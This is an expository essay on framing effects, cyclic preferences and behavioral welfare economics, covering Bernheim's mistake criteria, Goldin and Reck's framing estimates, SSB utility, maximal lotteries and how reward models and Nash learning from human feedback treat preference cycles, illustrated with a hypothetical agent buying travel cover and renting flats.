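In 2016, Bernheim argued that economists have good grounds to overrule a choice only if the person misunderstood what the options would lead to. In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes apples better than pears, but she takes the yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it holds bananas, her favourite. Her choice of box is therefore a bad guide to her taste in fruit, which is not itself mistaken.

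This avoids a circularity that Bernheim finds in other definitions of a mistake. Economists often call a choice mistaken when it conflicts with the person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that weren't mistaken. Someone can check whether Norma knew what was in the box without first knowing her true preferences.

The traveller's agent could do the same by asking the traveller, under each wording, what the policy pays and when. If the refund wording leads the traveller to expect a voucher when the policy pays cash, the agent would have a reason to discard the €40 price. If the traveller understands the policy equally well under both wordings, Bernheim would keep both prices and accept that the cover is worth somewhere between €40 and €60.

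A check of understanding can miss mistakes, so researchers have looked for broader tests. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three methods in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions:

- **Understanding:** check whether the person has the facts right.
- **Confidence:** ask how sure the person is about the choice.
- **Pattern matching:** see whether the same behaviour appears in a similar task without risk, where it is clearly a mistake.

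They applied the methods to two common patterns in choices between gambles. One is a reluctance to take even small risks. The other is the common ratio effect, in which a person prefers a certain €3,000 to an 80% chance of €4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of €4,000 to a 25% chance of €3,000. The second choice is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by four, so someone who maximises expected utility would not switch.

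The methods gave contradictory results. Checks of understanding gave no reason to call either pattern a mistake. Pattern matching implied that both were mistakes, while the confidence ratings implied that people who didn't show the patterns were the ones making mistakes.

Bernheim and colleagues then looked into why, and found that people often reported low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly or because they liked the two options almost equally. In the tasks without risk, some people wrongly thought there was a risk, and most of the resemblance disappeared among those who weren't confused. Checks of understanding were more reliable but missed a substantial share of the mistakes in tasks with a known right answer.

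If the traveller hesitates at €50, the agent shouldn't treat that as a sign of error, because €50 is only €10 from each of the traveller's prices. Passing a test of understanding doesn't prove that a choice is sound either. Bernheim and colleagues use such tests only to exclude choices, and they doubt that any evidence could show that someone who understood the facts and calculated correctly was pursuing the wrong aims.

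Sometimes there is much stronger evidence for trusting one framing over another. In the experiment with two urns of tickets, most undergraduates who saw one listing chose a gamble that was worse for anyone who prefers more money to less. Few chose it under the other listing, so an agent can trust that listing. There is no comparable evidence for either description of the traveller's cover.

Ferreira would let the person decide, counting only the choices they say they would want to repeat. The traveller might confirm the purchase and disown the refusal, or the reverse. But Ferreira accepts that these answers can also depend on framing, so the agent would have to ask in more than one way.

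### Modelling the error and subtracting it

If the agent knew how a description distorts the traveller's answers, it could work backwards to the undistorted value. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed such a correction in 2001. Analysts often measure how much people value an outcome by offering them gambles, and different methods give different values for the same person. The three researchers attributed these differences to two distortions described by prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice: people give losses more weight than equal gains, and they misjudge the importance of probabilities. The researchers took typical sizes for both distortions from earlier research and calculated which values would have produced people's answers. In their experiment, this removed the discrepancy between two standard methods. They recommended the correction for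 cases where the analyst can't discuss the inconsistency with the person.

Typical sizes may not fit a particular person, though. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains. If the agent divided the traveller's €60 by 2.25, it would value the cover at about €27, which is less than the traveller would pay under either description.

The agent could fit the error to the traveller's own answers instead, but many models fit them perfectly.

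| Assumed error | Value of the cover | Decision at €50 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the loss wording distorts | €40 | Decline |
| Only the refund wording distorts | €60 | Buy |
| Both distort by the same number of euros | €50 | Indifferent |
| Both distort by the same proportion | €48.99 | Decline |

*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) shows that the problem is general. Economists often describe people who put off saving as giving extra weight to the present over all later times. These people may really want to be patient but have temptation exaggerate the present, or they may really want to spend early but have anxiety exaggerate the future. Both theories predict the same choices, so choices can't show which is right, but the theories imply opposite advice about saving.

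Every row of the table also assumes that the traveller has one true value for the cover, which critics of "purified" preferences deny.

### Learning from people the frame doesn't sway

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, avoid a detailed model of the error by starting with people who would choose the same option under either frame. Usually each person faces only one frame, so nobody can observe directly who these people are. Four assumptions make it possible to study them as a group:

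- What people prefer does not depend on the frame.
- Which frame a person sees is unrelated to how that person would choose.
- People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
- If the frame changes people's choices, it pushes them all in the same direction.

Let Y₁ be the share who choose an option when the frame favours it, and Y₀ the share who choose it when the frame doesn't. Anyone who chooses the option without the frame's help would also choose it with that help, so a share Y₀ would choose it either way. By the same reasoning, a share 1 − Y₁ would reject it either way. Among people the frame doesn't sway, the share who prefer the option is therefore

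Y₀ / (Y₀ + 1 − Y₁).

Goldin and Reck applied this to Madrian and Shea's data on pension enrolment, where 49.1% of employees took part when they had to opt in and 85.9% did when enrolment was automatic. The default therefore didn't sway 63.2% of employees (49.1% who would take part either way and 14.1% who would stay out either way), and 77.7% of that group (0.491 / 0.632) preferred to take part.

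The calculation leaves out the other 36.8% of employees, whose choices depended on the default. The share of all employees who prefer to take part is between 49.1% and 85.9%, depending on what this group wants. Goldin and Reck estimate that 70.9% of the group prefer to take part, assuming they resemble unswayed employees of the same age, sex, race and pay. The estimate is 56.1% under a different model, in which people override the default only if enough is at stake for them. Without the fourth assumption, the data show only that at least 35% of all employees prefer to take part.

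Suppose a company sells the traveller's cover at €50 and picks the wording at random. If 70% of customers buy under the loss wording and 45% under the refund wording, then 75% would choose the same way under either wording, and 60% of those want the cover. But the traveller belongs to the other 25%, so the result is at best indirect evidence about what people in that group want.

Goldin and Reck suggest finding something that makes people less susceptible to framing without changing what they want, such as more time to decide. Suppose that, with an extra hour, 58% of customers buy under the loss wording and 48% under the refund wording. The share of customers unswayed by the wording rises from 75% to 90%. Of the 15 percentage points added, 3 are customers who want the cover and 12 are customers who don't. The agent now has some reason to decline on behalf of a traveller it can't consult,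 because most people who stopped depending on the wording didn't want the cover at €50. If the traveller can be consulted but still gives both prices after an hour's thought, the agent has evidence only about what other people want.

### Why watching the traveller for longer would not help

It might seem that an agent could separate preferences from errors if it observed enough behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it could not, even with unlimited observation. Their argument runs as follows:

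1. Divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Suppose the agent can already predict every action in every situation.
2. Any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For example, a planner could ignore the wants and produce the observed actions anyway.
3. The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.
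4. Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. The person may want nothing and act from fixed habit, or want exactly what they do and always succeed, or want the opposite and always fail. Each takes little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation must be able to produce.
5. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation gives the same behaviour and a program of about the same length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.
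6. A sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it occurs.

The last step is a conjecture, and Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's errors would have to include many such details. The earlier steps assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

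Carrying out the traveller's choices as they stand corresponds to one of the absurd explanations, in which the traveller wants to buy when the page mentions a loss, wants to decline when it mentions a refund, and always does what they want. The agent can't rule out this explanation by watching more purchases, because the explanation already predicts them all.

Despite this argument, the agent may still be able to learn what people want. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that can't be learned from observation alone. One such assumption is that the same payment is worth the same under either description, which rules out the explanation that the traveller's choices simply reflect what they want. Another is that people want what they choose when they understand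 the facts. With enough of these assumptions, the agent can infer a price, but that price depends partly on the assumptions.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision may also help show what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his hand is better. If we could see that she was calculating the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know how to interpret the steps in her thinking.

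The choice of assumptions matters even more if the agent can influence the traveller. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system may show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they like the products. An agent would make the same mistake if it chose the loss wording and then treated the sale as proof of what the traveller wants.

### Can it be reasonable to respond to a frame?

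All these repairs treat at least some of the traveller's responses as unreliable or inconclusive. Some researchers reply that people can have good reasons to let an option's description affect their choice.

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. People are more likely to call a half-filled cup "half empty" if it used to be full, so the phrase is evidence that it was. Similarly, if a friend who flies a lot talks about "losing your fare", the traveller may reasonably infer that cancellations are common and pay more for cover.

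If that is why the prices differ, the agent should find out how often people cancel, tell the traveller, and ask again, rather than average the prices. The traveller would then have nothing more to learn about the risk from the wording. There may never have been anything to learn from it if the seller chose it because it sells more policies. Sher and McKenzie's argument also doesn't easily explain why a traveller who knows that both descriptions refer to the same policy would still give two prices.

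Evidence from the pension plan also suggests that the information a default conveys doesn't fully explain its effect. If employees had read the default contribution rate as advice, those hired before automatic enrolment should have moved towards it too. Goldin and Reck report that they did not.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020), arguing that a person can rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that both describe the same thing. His example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis or abandon his fleet's expedition. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will means murdering her. Bermúdez thinks this can be rational because each description brings out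 different reasons, and no neutral description captures them all.

The traveller's preferences have the same structure, with the €50 in the middle. But Agamemnon's descriptions refer to two features of the act, obedience and killing, that both matter a great deal. A critic can reply that the act has both features however Agamemnon describes it, so he should weigh them together. In the traveller's case, it is harder to identify anything that "avoiding a loss" conveys and "securing a refund" omits, since the policy pays the same sum in the same circumstances. The traveller might say that losing the fare would feel like a personal failure, and the agent could then ask whether the cover would prevent that feeling.

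Even if Bermúdez is right about the traveller, the agent still has to buy the cover at €50 or decline it, and it has no reason to let the seller's wording decide. But his view changes what Bernheim and Rangel's range of €40 to €60 means. If the traveller has one true value, the range reflects the agent's uncertainty about it, but there is no single price to discover if the traveller knowingly holds both valuations.

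## How can an agent choose from a cycle without an ordering?

Suppose all three flats are still free, and the agent does not want to change any of the tenant's answers. It could run a knockout, comparing two flats and then comparing the winner with the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with C and A, C wins and then loses to B. The flat that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner.

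Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) list this weakness, agenda manipulation, as one of three penalties for intransitive choice. The others are the money pump and "non-extendability", the difficulty of using pairwise preferences to choose from the whole list. One way around that difficulty is to let the agent consider lotteries over the flats as well as the flats.

### A number for each pair

An ordinary utility function gives each option a number. Skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility instead gives a number φ(p,q) to each pair of lotteries, and the person prefers p to q exactly when that number is positive. A flat counts as a lottery that is certain to produce that flat. Germain Kreweras first described such functions in 1961, according to *Nontransitive Preferences* by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who worked out axioms for them in 1982.

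The function has two properties:

- **Skew symmetry:** φ(p,q) = −φ(q,p). If φ(A,B) is 300, then φ(B,A) is −300.
- **Bilinearity:** φ is linear in each argument. For a mixture of p and q with weights λ and 1 − λ, φ(λp + (1 − λ)q, r) = λφ(p,r) + (1 − λ)φ(q,r).

Because of bilinearity, the values for pairs of flats determine everything else:

φ(p,q) = Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x,y), summed over all flats x and y.

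An agent can compare two lotteries by drawing one flat from each independently, measuring how strongly the tenant prefers the first to the second, and averaging over the possible draws. If the euro amounts measure strength of preference, φ(A,B) = 300, φ(B,C) = 200 and φ(C,A) = 100. A coin toss between A and B then beats C, because ½ × (−100) + ½ × 200 = 50.

*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) points out that expected utility is the special case of SSB utility in which φ(p,q) = u(p) − u(q). The values around any cycle then add up to zero. SSB utility doesn't require this, so it can represent the tenant's preferences, whose values around the cycle add up to €600.

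Using the euro amounts for φ is an assumption, because SSB utility describes how a person compares lotteries, which may not match what the person would pay. The agent can check by offering the tenant a choice between B for certain and a gamble between A and C. If the euro amounts are right, the tenant should be indifferent when the chance of A is 40%, since 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 200 = 0.

### What the theory keeps and what it drops

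*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) proves that an SSB function can represent a person's preferences if and only if they meet three conditions, two of which are continuity and convexity. Continuity means that small enough changes in the probabilities never undo a strict preference. Convexity means, among other things, that someone who prefers both p and q to r also prefers any mixture of p and q to r.

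The remaining condition, symmetry, restricts the pattern of indifference among any three lotteries. Fishburn justified it by saying that the degree to which a person prefers p to q is equal and opposite to the degree to which they prefer q to p. He said he was "a bit uncertain" whether this was a testable claim or just a convention.

The theory drops transitivity and also independence, a standard axiom of expected utility. Independence says that a person who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. The tenant prefers A to B by €300 but is indifferent between the two coin tosses:

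¼ × (φ(A,B) + φ(A,C) + φ(C,B) + φ(C,C)) = ¼ × (300 − 100 − 200 + 0) = 0.

Many people violate independence anyway, as the common ratio effect shows. Adding transitivity and independence to the three conditions brings back expected utility.

Choices can be consistent even when the preferences behind them are not transitive. The economist Amartya Sen studied two consistency conditions. Contraction requires that an option chosen from a long list also be chosen from any shorter list that contains it. Expansion requires that an option chosen from each of two lists also be chosen from the merged list. Brandl and Brandt adapt both conditions to choices among lotteries and prove that a person's choices satisfy them exactly when those choices come from continuous and convex preferences, which need not be transitive.

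### How regret theory fits in

Regret theory, which predicted the direction of cycles in the 1991 experiment, has almost the same form. Let f(s) be what gamble f pays if state s occurs, for example if a particular ticket comes up. A person prefers f to g exactly when

Σ P(s) ψ(f(s), g(s)) > 0, summed over all states s.

Here ψ(x,y) measures how good it is to receive x when the other gamble would have paid y, and ψ(x,y) = −ψ(y,x). If the two gambles are independent, the chance that the first pays x and the second pays y is p(x)q(y). The sum then becomes the SSB formula, so the two theories coincide.

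They can disagree when one draw settles both gambles. Fishburn gives an example with four equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| 2 | $9,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| 4 | $7,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,000 |

Gamble 1 pays $1,000 more than gamble 2 in three states and $3,000 less in the fourth. The same is true of gamble 2 against 3, 3 against 4, and 4 against 1. Someone who counts the states in which a gamble pays more will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1, while someone who dreads a large regret will cycle the other way. If regret grows with the square of the gap, for instance, the three small gains count for 3 and the large loss for 9. But under SSB utility over lotteries, the four gambles are equal, because each offers the same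 four prizes with the same probabilities.

*Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) derives the state-by-state form from Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility, after weakening the ordering axiom and adding a dominance condition. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014) report in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries* that preferences based on state-by-state regret are transitive only if they are expected utility preferences, so if this kind of regret affects a person's choices, their preferences can't be transitive everywhere.

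### Why there is always a lottery that nothing beats

No single flat is at least as good as the other two, but some lottery over the flats is at least as good as every flat and every other lottery. The proof uses an imaginary game.

1. Two players each secretly name a flat. If the first names x and the second names y, the second pays the first φ(x,y) euros. A negative amount means that the first player pays.
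2. The players may draw lots to decide what to name. If the first uses lottery p and the second uses q, the first receives φ(p,q) on average.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that the game has a value, v. The first player has a lottery p\* that earns at least v on average, whatever the second player does. The second has a lottery q\* that keeps the average payment down to v or less.
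4. Since p\* earns at least v against every lottery, it does so against p\* itself. By skew symmetry φ(p\*,p\*) = −φ(p\*,p\*), so φ(p\*,p\*) is 0 and v can't be above 0.
5. Similarly, q\* keeps the payment down to v against q\* itself. That payment is also 0, so v can't be below 0.
6. The value is therefore 0, and φ(p\*,q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q.

Such a p\* is called a maximal lottery. Kreweras proposed a version for voting that depends only on which option wins each majority vote, and Fishburn proposed one in 1984 that also uses the margins. Researchers have since applied the idea to training and evaluating AI models.

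An agent can find a maximal lottery quickly by linear programming, even for a list of options so long that searching for the nearest consistent ordering would be impractical. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer prove that if one option beats all the others, the only maximal lottery gives that option with certainty.

### The tenant's lottery

For a cycle of three, the agent can work out the probabilities by hand. It only has to compare the lottery with single flats, because the result against any other lottery is an average of those. Write a, b and c for the chances of A, B and C. The lottery must satisfy

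- against A: c × φ(C,A) − b × φ(A,B) ≥ 0
- against B: a × φ(A,B) − c × φ(B,C) ≥ 0
- against C: b × φ(B,C) − a × φ(C,A) ≥ 0

Multiply the first line by φ(B,C), the second by φ(C,A) and the third by φ(A,B), then add them. Everything on the left cancels. Three numbers that are each at least zero can only add up to zero if all of them are zero, so every line must be an exact equality. This gives

a : b : c = φ(B,C) : φ(C,A) : φ(A,B).

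Each flat's chance of being chosen is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. For the tenant, the ratio is 200 : 100 : 300, so the chances are 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C.

| The lottery compared with | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 × (−300) + 1/2 × 100 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 × 300 + 1/2 × (−200) | 0 |
| C | 1/3 × (−100) + 1/6 × 200 | 0 |

The lottery is most likely to pick C, which the Kemeny ranking puts last and HodgeRank puts joint last. Both methods put A first. C gets the highest probability because it is the only flat the tenant prefers to A, and only by €100. The tenant prefers A to B by €300, so C must be three times as likely as B to keep the tenant from preferring A to the lottery.

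The zeros also mean that the tenant is indifferent between the lottery and each of the flats, so the lottery isn't better than any of them. Its one advantage is that the tenant prefers nothing else to it, whereas for each flat there is another the tenant prefers. Brandl and Brandt call this kind of tie "somewhat unusual" and explain that it happens only when every option has some chance of winning.

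This method doesn't help the traveller. An SSB function needs a single value for the comparison between the cover and €50, but the traveller has two, +10 under the loss wording and −10 under the refund wording. Treating the two descriptions as different options doesn't help either, because the agent would still buy the cover whenever the seller used the loss wording.

### The case for groups

For the three flatmates, the agent can use majority margins as the strengths. Every margin is one vote, so each flat gets a chance of 1/3. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, give a strong argument for choosing this way. They prove that, under some mild background conditions, maximal lotteries are the only voting method with both of these properties:

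- **Population-consistency:** if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, they also choose it when they vote together.
- **Composition-consistency:** if every voter ranks several similar options next to each other, adding more of them doesn't change the chances of the rest. The similar options divide their share as they would if nothing else were on the list.

No method that avoids chance has both properties. The second is useful to an agent that searches websites, where a landlord may list one flat several times. If the agent picked among the listings with equal probability, a second listing for A would raise the chance of renting A from 1/3 to 1/2. With a maximal lottery, the two listings would share A's original 1/3 chance.

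The original proof described an electorate only by the fraction of voters with each ranking, but Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove the result for a finite number of individual voters. They also show that neither property is enough alone. Choosing a random voter's favourite is population-consistent but not composition-consistent, and the reverse is true of cubing the majority margins before computing the lottery. The theorem also needs an unlimited supply of possible options, since other methods can have both properties when the supply is finite.

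Flatmates also have a reason to vote under this method. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer prove that if SSB utilities measure welfare, a group of voters never lowers its own total welfare by voting instead of staying away. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1988 that no method without chance can both choose the option that beats every other by majority, whenever one exists, and ensure that no voter is worse off for having voted.

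*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* reaches the same lotteries starting from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow asked for a group ranking that respects unanimous preferences and orders any two options without regard to the others. He proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can always provide one. Brandl and Brandt drop the transitivity requirement and allow lotteries. If there are at least five options and all voters count equally, the only rule that then meets Arrow's other conditions is to add up the voters' SSB functions.

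In Brandl and Brandt's example, a parliament of 100 delegates divides a budget. Majorities prefer proposal A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10 and C to A by 10. The formula gives A, B and C weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and gives a fourth proposal no weight. The parliament can use these weights to mix the three budgets without drawing lots. For example, education gets 40% of the money under A, 30% under B and 20% under C, so it gets 25% under the mixture.

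### What carries over to one person

None of these theorems shows that the tenant's euro amounts are the right strengths. Population-consistency is about merging groups of voters, and the tenant is one person. The theorem based on Arrow's conditions even rules out differences in strength within an individual's preferences. Each voter must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better option, however much better that option is.

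Applying that rule to the tenant would make all three strengths equal. The agent could also cube the amounts, as in the 2026 paper's counterexample. The answers about the flats fit all of these versions, but the versions predict different answers about gambles.

| Strengths of A over B, B over C, C over A | Chance of A at which a gamble between A and C equals B | Lottery over A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
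| 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 300, 200, 100 | 40% | 33%, 17%, 50% |
| 27, 8, 1 | 23% | 22%, 3%, 75% |

So the agent needs to ask the tenant about gambles before it can justify a particular lottery. If the tenant's answers don't fit any SSB function, the method doesn't apply. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments by Butler and Pogrebna as evidence that people favour the lottery more likely to give the better result, but Birnbaum disputes this reading.

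That rule can also create cycles among lotteries even for someone who ranks the options consistently, as in the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. A maximal lottery still exists, but the cycle remains.

### Before and after the draw

Brandl and Brandt respond to the money pump by noting that the broker never offers all the possibilities at once. Someone who could choose from every mixture of the three options would pick the best one and, they argue, "would not be tempted to exchange it". This is correct before the draw, because the tenant is indifferent between the lottery and each flat, so the agent would refuse to pay even €1 to exchange the lottery for a flat.

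After the draw, the tenant has a flat instead of a lottery, so the money pump works again. The broker can wait for the result and then charge €99 to swap A for C, €299 to swap B for A, or €199 to swap C for B. A full round would still cost the tenant €597.

The tenant has good reason to forbid these swaps in advance. Suppose the broker makes only one offer after the draw. The average fee is 1/3 × 99 + 1/6 × 299 + 1/2 × 199, or about €182. The swaps replace the original lottery with one that has chances of 1/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/3 for C. Judged before the draw, the new lottery is no better than the original, so the tenant loses €182 on average.

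The agent therefore has to commit to keeping the flat the lottery picks. That commitment could equally protect a flat picked by some other method, so the lottery supplies only a way of choosing. Even without such a commitment, though, brokers can't ruin everyone with cyclic preferences. Loomes and Sugden (1987) show in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* that, under their version of regret theory, a person with cyclic pairwise preferences won't trade in circles forever or lose everything to a money pump, but they could still lose smaller amounts.

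The tenant could avoid the draw by dividing the year between the flats, with four months in A, two in B and six in C. Division works better for budgets than for homes, since moving is expensive and few landlords offer a two-month lease. It also assumes that each month in a flat is worth the same as the last. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their approach doesn't account for diminishing returns or for options that are worth more in combination.

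Fishburn also objected, in a passage Brandl and Brandt quote, that the money pump "applies transitive thinking", in the form of money, to preferences that are not transitive. But the tenant wants to keep the €597, and nothing about the flats makes that preference unreasonable.

### When the list or the answers change

If somebody else rents flat A, only B and C remain. The tenant prefers B, so B's chance rises from 1/6 to 1 and C's falls from 1/2 to 0. Even such large shifts do not violate contraction, because the original lottery is no longer available without A. With any two flats left, the agent rents the one the tenant said they prefer. An agent that had adopted the Kemeny ranking would rent A if only A and C remained, even though the tenant prefers C.

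The same feature lets sellers manipulate the draw. A landlord who wants to rent out B can raise B's chance of being chosen from 1/6 to 1 by persuading the agent that A is no longer available. Adding an option can also work if it beats one of the others. The agent should therefore check for itself which options are available before it draws.

Small changes in the answers can matter even more. The table shows what happens if the tenant's preference for C over A weakens and then reverses, while the other two preferences stay at €300 and €200.

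| Preference between C and A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C by €100 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| C by €10 | 39% | 2% | 59% |
| C by €1 | 40% | 0.2% | 60% |
| A by €1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The tenant becomes more likely to get C as their preference for C over A weakens, until a change of €2 removes C altogether. This is mathematically sound because a weaker preference means that a higher chance of C is needed to offset A's large advantage over B. But few tenants would expect their agent to behave like this, and nobody states such preferences to the nearest euro.

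The effect is strongest when the broker sets the fees. Suppose the agent already holds A and chooses by lottery among three plans that form a cycle, which are keeping A, stopping at C for €99 and stopping at B for €298. With fees included, the tenant prefers C to A by €1, B to C by €1 and A to B by €598. The maximal lottery therefore gives a 99.7% chance of paying €99 for C, although the tenant likes that only €1 more than keeping A for free.

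### Is chance a fair answer for one person?

When people disagree, drawing lots can be fair. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig give the simplest case, a group split evenly between two options, where any fixed choice favours one half over the other. Drawing lots likewise gives each flatmate a one-third chance of their favourite flat, so none of them can complain that the agent took sides.

What matters is how well the result suits the tenant, since there is no rival to whom the agent owes fairness. The tenant can be pictured as a committee whose members care separately about rent, commute and size, much as Green and Hojman explain inconsistent choices by conflicting rankings within one person. Even then, fairness does not require giving the wish for a short commute an equal chance against the wish for low rent.

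By that standard, there is a case for renting A. The tenant would then prefer C by €100, whereas with B they would prefer A by €300, and with C they would prefer B by €200. The average for the lottery is about €183. A defender of the lottery can answer that choosing A ignores the tenant's preference for C over A. But whichever flat the lottery picks, the tenant will also prefer another one.

Choosing at random is easier to accept when the same choice comes up often. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig give the examples of colleagues deciding where to have lunch each day and an internet radio station choosing the next song. Over many lunches, the results come close to the chosen proportions, and one bad draw does little harm. They warn that someone who dislikes risk may prefer a sure result when the choice comes up only once, as it does for a tenant signing a two-year lease. If the tenant would rather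 get any one of the three flats for certain than draw among them, the SSB function misrepresents the tenant's preferences.

*Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory* (Fishburn, 1991) surveys theories that take cyclic preferences seriously. Fishburn believed that reasonable people sometimes hold them sincerely. An agent that agrees with him can use a maximal lottery without reversing any preference the tenant stated. The agent must add preferences, because the tenant stated only three, all about flats, and the method requires preferences about every possible gamble. Unlike a repaired ranking, these additions don't contradict the tenant's answers, and the agent can test some of them by asking.

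The agent can also compute the lottery without drawing from it and use the results to shorten a list. Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig simulated votes with up to 30 options and found that, on average, fewer than four had any chance of winning. An agent with cyclic preferences over 30 flats might similarly discard the flats with no chance. The tenant's list would stay the same, since A, B and C all have some chance.

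## What happens when AI models are trained on cyclic preferences?

An agent built on a language model acts on preferences it learned in training as well as on its principal's. The reward models used in that training give each answer a single score, so fitting one repairs any cycle in the data, and the scores can't be used to tell whether there was a cycle.

### How a single score removes a cycle

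The usual reward model follows a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described in 1952. If r(x) is the score of answer x, then

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

If two options have equal scores, each is chosen half the time, and if x scores 0.69 higher, x is chosen two times in three. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

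Suppose people prefer answer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three, as the three flatmates would. At the best-fitting scores, each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate. Each answer wins 2/3 of the time against one rival and 1/3 against the other, which averages to one half. Only equal scores meet this condition, so the fitted model predicts an even split on every pair, just as it would if the annotators had tossed coins. The tenant's three answers, without the euro amounts, would also produce a three-way tie, since each flat has one win and one loss.

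More generally, Halpern and colleagues show that if every answer can have its own score, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against the answers in the comparison data. This is the Borda count again, so the ranking depends on which comparisons the developers collect.

If nobody compares A with C, for example, A scores 0.69 higher than B, and B scores 0.69 higher than C. The model then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although A loses to C two times in three. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that leaving out a different pair would put B or C on top.

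Duplicates can also determine which option wins. If we add a paraphrase of A that people like exactly as much as A, C beats two of its three rivals. C's average win rate rises to 5/9, while B's falls to 4/9 and A's stays at 1/2. C now has the highest score, although nobody's opinion has changed.

The next stage of training can magnify such small differences in score, even though it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If the scores are equal, the model gives each answer as often as it did before, but if one answer scores slightly higher and the penalty is weak, the model gives that answer almost every time. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, relies on the same formula.

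Framing effects can survive this process because a reward model scores an answer together with its prompt. If the seller's wording is part of the prompt, the model can learn that "buy the cover" is the better answer after the loss wording and the worse after the refund wording. An agent trained on the traveller's choices would then reproduce them.

### Training towards an equilibrium

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed keeping the comparisons instead of reducing them to scores. Their preference model reads two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. They then look for a policy π, meaning a language model's probabilities of giving each answer, that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent π′:

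maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first considering this kind of objective, earlier that year. This objective defines a two-player game whose solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. For one prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty, the solution is a maximal lottery based on majority margins.

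Nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt, so the method approaches the equilibrium by repeated play:

1. The current model writes an answer to a prompt.
2. An opponent writes another. In the main version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that the current model's answer wins.
4. Training makes that answer more likely if the probability is above one half and less likely if it is below, after adjusting for the penalty.

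In pure self-play, the opponent is the current model, so training can go in circles. A model that mostly writes A learns to write C, which beats A, then B, which beats C, and then A again. Munos and colleagues proved that their blended version settles at the equilibrium in a simplified setting where training can adjust each answer's probability separately. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analysed simple self-play under more realistic conditions, found a possible stability problem, and proposed a stabilised version called Nash Prox.

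The penalty changes the equilibrium itself. Suppose the starting model writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and people's preferences form the symmetric cycle. Solving the penalised game gives these probabilities:

| Weight of the penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 7% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 29% | 37% |
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |

C gains first because it beats A, which the starting model writes most often. Training on the fitted scores would leave the model at 80%, 10% and 10% at any penalty weight, because the scores are equal. With a heavy penalty, the equilibrium depends more on how often the starting model writes each response than on the annotators' disagreement.

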